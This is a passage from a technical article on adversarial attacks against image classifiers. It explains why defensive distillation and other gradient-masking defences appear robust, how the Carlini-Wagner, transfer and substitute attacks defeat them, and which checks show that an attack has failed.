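The recorded probabilities contain more information than labels, for example that a particular 7 looks a little like a 1. The extra information was meant to reduce overfitting, which some researchers blamed for adversarial examples.

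Defensive distillation also makes the logits larger. During training, softmax divides them by T, so the network compensates by learning logits about T times as large. They stay that large when T is set to 1 after training. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

Suppose distillation multiplies the four-pixel classifier's logits by exactly 100. They become 100, 0 and −100, but A and B still tie at the same pictures, the nearest of which is still 0.2 from the starting picture. But B's probability at the starting picture falls from 0.24 to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Standard 32-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸, and many programs round anything smaller to zero. A's probability rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero for every pixel, so FGSM returns the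 original picture.

### Why the older attacks failed

The 2013 L-BFGS search stopped immediately on distilled networks because the loss gradients were zero. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner replaced the cross-entropy loss with their logit penalty. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T before softmax would also keep the gradients from vanishing.

They give the same explanation for DeepFool and for JSMA-F, the version of JSMA that uses softmax probabilities. The explanation fits DeepFool only if that attack also used probabilities. With logits, DeepFool divides a score gap by the length of a gradient difference, and multiplying every logit by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged.

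JSMA-Z uses logits, so its gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner attribute its failure on distilled networks to the equal weight it gives every class, however unlikely. In their account, distillation magnifies the logits of unlikely classes, and small variations in those logits make the attack reject useful pixels. Scale alone cannot be the cause, because multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies every saliency score by 10,000 and leaves the pixels in the same order. The distilled network must also differ in some other way, which may be why Wiyatno and Xu later found that JSMA-Z fooled their distilled network on every picture.

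FGSM's failure against distillation is the least understood case. The gradients were almost always zero at first, as expected, but the attack still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T. They write that they are "unable to explain this phenomenon".

All three of their own attacks succeeded on every picture they tried against networks distilled at T = 100. The table shows the average size of the change for random target classes:

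| Attack | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR10, ordinary | CIFAR10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that defensive distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little too strong for CIFAR10, where the L2 and L∞ sizes of the adversarial perturbations rose by about 80%. The resulting L∞ size of 0.023 is still below the usual CIFAR10 budget of 8/255, or about 0.031.

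Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell quickly as the temperature rose, but the adversarial examples found by their L2 attack were no farther from the original images on average (the correlation between distance and temperature was −0.05).

### The same rounding in undefended models

Even an undefended network can have zero gradients that make an attack fail. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. With PGD at ε = 0.031, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 500 filled-in bubbles on a small convolutional network, and for all 500 filled-in and all 500 empty bubbles on a ResNet-20. Both networks were so confident that softmax gave one class a probability of 1. A modified version of AutoAttack's difference of logits ratio loss solved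 the problem.

Rounding can also distort a gradient before it reaches zero. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), the correct class's part of the gradient rounds to zero first, because 32-bit numbers are spaced much farther apart near 1 than near 0. If the four-pixel classifier's logits are 20 times their usual size, the computed gradient points along (2, 1, 1, 1) instead of (4, 2, 2, 1). The paper proposes a change to how software computes softmax and cross-entropy to prevent both errors.

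An attacker can also rescale the logits. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides the logits by the gap between the two largest and multiplies them by a factor t before computing the cross-entropy. With t = 1, the distilled logits of 100, 0 and −100 become 1, 0 and −1 again, and the attacker does not need to know the temperature. Yu and colleagues derive the t that minimises the rounding error. On MNIST, CIFAR10 and CIFAR-100, attacks using their loss were stronger than those using ordinary cross-entropy, the Carlini-Wagner loss or the difference of logits ratio.

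### Attacking without the defended model's gradients

Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for a defence that leaves the attacker without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, has no useful gradient, but adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of it often fool the original.

An attacker can get around gradient masking by computing the gradients on another model. Carlini and Wagner used this to test defences. They made adversarial examples on an undefended model, with κ high enough that that model strongly preferred the wrong class, and ran them on the defended one. On MNIST, their examples always fooled a distilled network at κ = 40. They argue that a defence must stop such transfer, because otherwise an attacker can make the examples on an easier model.

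Attacks using a substitute model trained on queries also defeated distillation. Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. White-box FGSM failed against these networks, but examples made by running FGSM on the substitute succeeded against them at every temperature. The substitute was not distilled, so its gradients were still usable.

They then tested networks trained on FGSM examples. The table shows how often FGSM examples from the substitute fooled the defended MNIST network, how often white-box FGSM fooled it, and how often the substitute's examples fooled the substitute itself:

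| Training ε | Attack ε | Substitute on target | White-box on target | Substitute on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 38.54% | 10.12% | 94.91% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 71.25% | 43.29% | 99.75% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31% | 0.91% | 93.55% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 10.30% | 29.56% | 99.48% |

The substitute attack did much better than the white-box attack against the network trained with perturbations of 0.15, a clear sign of gradient masking. But Papernot and colleagues conclude that training with larger perturbations prevents the black-box attack.

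The 1.31% figure supports that conclusion for this attack, but it does not prove that the network is robust at ε = 0.3. Both attacks used FGSM, the method the network had trained against, at the same ε. Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network also resisted the single-step attack it had trained on, but not an iterative one. Papernot and colleagues' table includes no iterative attack.

The substitute may also have been a poor guide to the defended network. At ε = 0.4, its examples succeeded about a third as often as white-box FGSM examples, so the substitute attack missed many adversarial examples that a single gradient step on the defended network could find.

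*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found that a network trained on single-step examples can learn to make its own gradient less informative. Such networks resisted white-box single-step attacks but made more errors on examples transferred from other models. The paper therefore recommends testing every defence with both kinds of attack.

### Obfuscated gradients

Distillation was not an isolated case. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference, ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that results from the defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. The team describes three kinds:

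| Kind | Typical cause | How to attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | Replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | Random changes to the picture or the network | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computations | Rewrite the picture in variables that avoid the chain |

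Thermometer encoding is an example of the first kind. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 gives the same code, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp on the backward pass.

The defence's inventors had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR10 at ε = 0.031 under their own white-box attack. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, which should have been a warning that their attack was weak. The new attack lowered it to 30%. A network with PGD adversarial training and no encoding kept 47% accuracy, so the encoding seems to have made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues think this is because the inventors trained the network on examples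 from their own weaker attack.

The original tests of a defence that switches off neurons at random used only a single-step gradient attack. Athalye and colleagues used an iterative attack that averaged ten gradients at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not lower the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for PGD adversarial training. This failure is better evidence of robustness than the earlier failed attacks, because they had just broken most of the other defences they examined and had looked for ways to break this one.

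### Checks on a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of the gradients:

- **A single-step attack beats an iterative one.** The iterative attack has more chances to improve the perturbation, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck or uses a bad step size.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can.
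- **An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.** At an L∞ size of 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- **Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.**
- **A larger budget does not increase the success rate.** FGSM on ImageNet showed this sign between 2/255 and 32/255. The cause there was FGSM's single long step, so the sign can point to a weak attack as well as to a masked gradient.

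*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds that if doubling the number of steps raises an attack's success rate, the attack had not finished. The paper also recommends combining the results of different attacks picture by picture. If two attacks each fool a model on a different half of the pictures, the model's accuracy under attack is zero, although it is 50% under either attack alone.

The checks can distinguish two defences that look equally good at first. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild a picture before classifying it. One compression model did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used approximate gradients. Another withstood all of these attacks, and PGD using that model's true gradients was usually the strongest or close to it, as it should be.

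Passing the checks does not prove robustness either. The 2019 paper calls its own checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample, a defence called parametric noise injection (PNI) that adds random noise inside the network. Its inventors had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined one version with adversarial training and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 4/255:

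| Network | Ordinary ten-step PGD | PGD with 25 gradients averaged per step |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 50.94% | – |
| Adversarial training with PNI | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seemed to raise accuracy by almost ten points but actually lowered it by more than six. The network without noise gives the same gradient every time, so an attack on it does not need to average gradients. Most of the defended network's robustness still came from adversarial training. The only thing the checks did not reveal was that the noise did not help.

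People can also explain away a warning sign. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that correcting one line of code was enough to break a defence called Sabre. When asked whether iterative attacks did better than single-step ones, Sabre's inventors answered that they would only if they did not alter images that were already misclassified. The inventors also left attacks designed specifically against Sabre for future work.

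*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, finds that no single method covers deterministic and random defences as well as models that handle several types of data or act as agents. Someone therefore has to study each defence and design an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do this by asking them to break published image defences on their own.

A mathematical proof can rule out adversarial examples within a given distance of an image, which no number of failed attacks can do. But such proofs usually cover only specific images and often take too much computation even for fairly small networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* notes that provable robustness is usually much lower than the robustness the best unproven defences appear to have.

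### Checking a substitute attack that fails

A failed substitute attack is harder to interpret than a failed white-box attack, because it may have failed only because the substitute was poor. Hashemi and colleagues used a substitute to attack the thermometer-encoded CIFAR10 network that Athalye and colleagues had trained, and succeeded 1% of the time at ε = 8/255. With almost the same budget, the white-box attack cut the network's accuracy from 88.59% to 30%, which means it fooled the network on about two thirds of the pictures it had classified correctly. Judged by the substitute attack alone, the network would have seemed much more robust than it was.

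Someone who sees such a low transfer rate can look for the cause in this order:

1. Run the adversarial examples on the substitute. If they do not fool even that model, the attack itself has failed.
2. Run them on an undefended version of the target. If they fail there too, the result is no evidence for the defence.
3. Increase ε and compare the results with random changes of the same size.
4. Try better substitutes, such as an undefended network trained on the target's own data, an adversarially trained network or several networks together. Use an iterative attack that continues well past the decision boundary.
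5. If the weights are available, run a white-box attack designed for the defence.

In Hashemi and colleagues' test, the success rate rose with ε but reached only 32% at ε = 32/255, beyond which people also struggled to recognise the pictures. The *MULDEF* experiment illustrates the second check. Its substitute examples did little harm even to an undefended CIFAR10 network, so the researchers could not have learned much about a defence from the same attack. Wang and colleagues' GoogLeNet was also undefended, and without a transfer rate, their poor substitute is not evidence that the network was robust.

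The 1.31% result passes the first check, because the examples fooled the substitute 93.55% of the time. The closest comparison for the second check is Papernot and colleagues' earlier attack on an undefended MNIST network, which succeeded on up to 75.74% of pictures at ε = 0.4. The network trained at ε = 0.3 misclassified only 10.30% at the same ε of 0.4, so the defence probably made this attack less effective. The comparison is imperfect because each substitute had learned from a different target. A fairer test would run the same examples on both networks, then attack the defended one with PGD.
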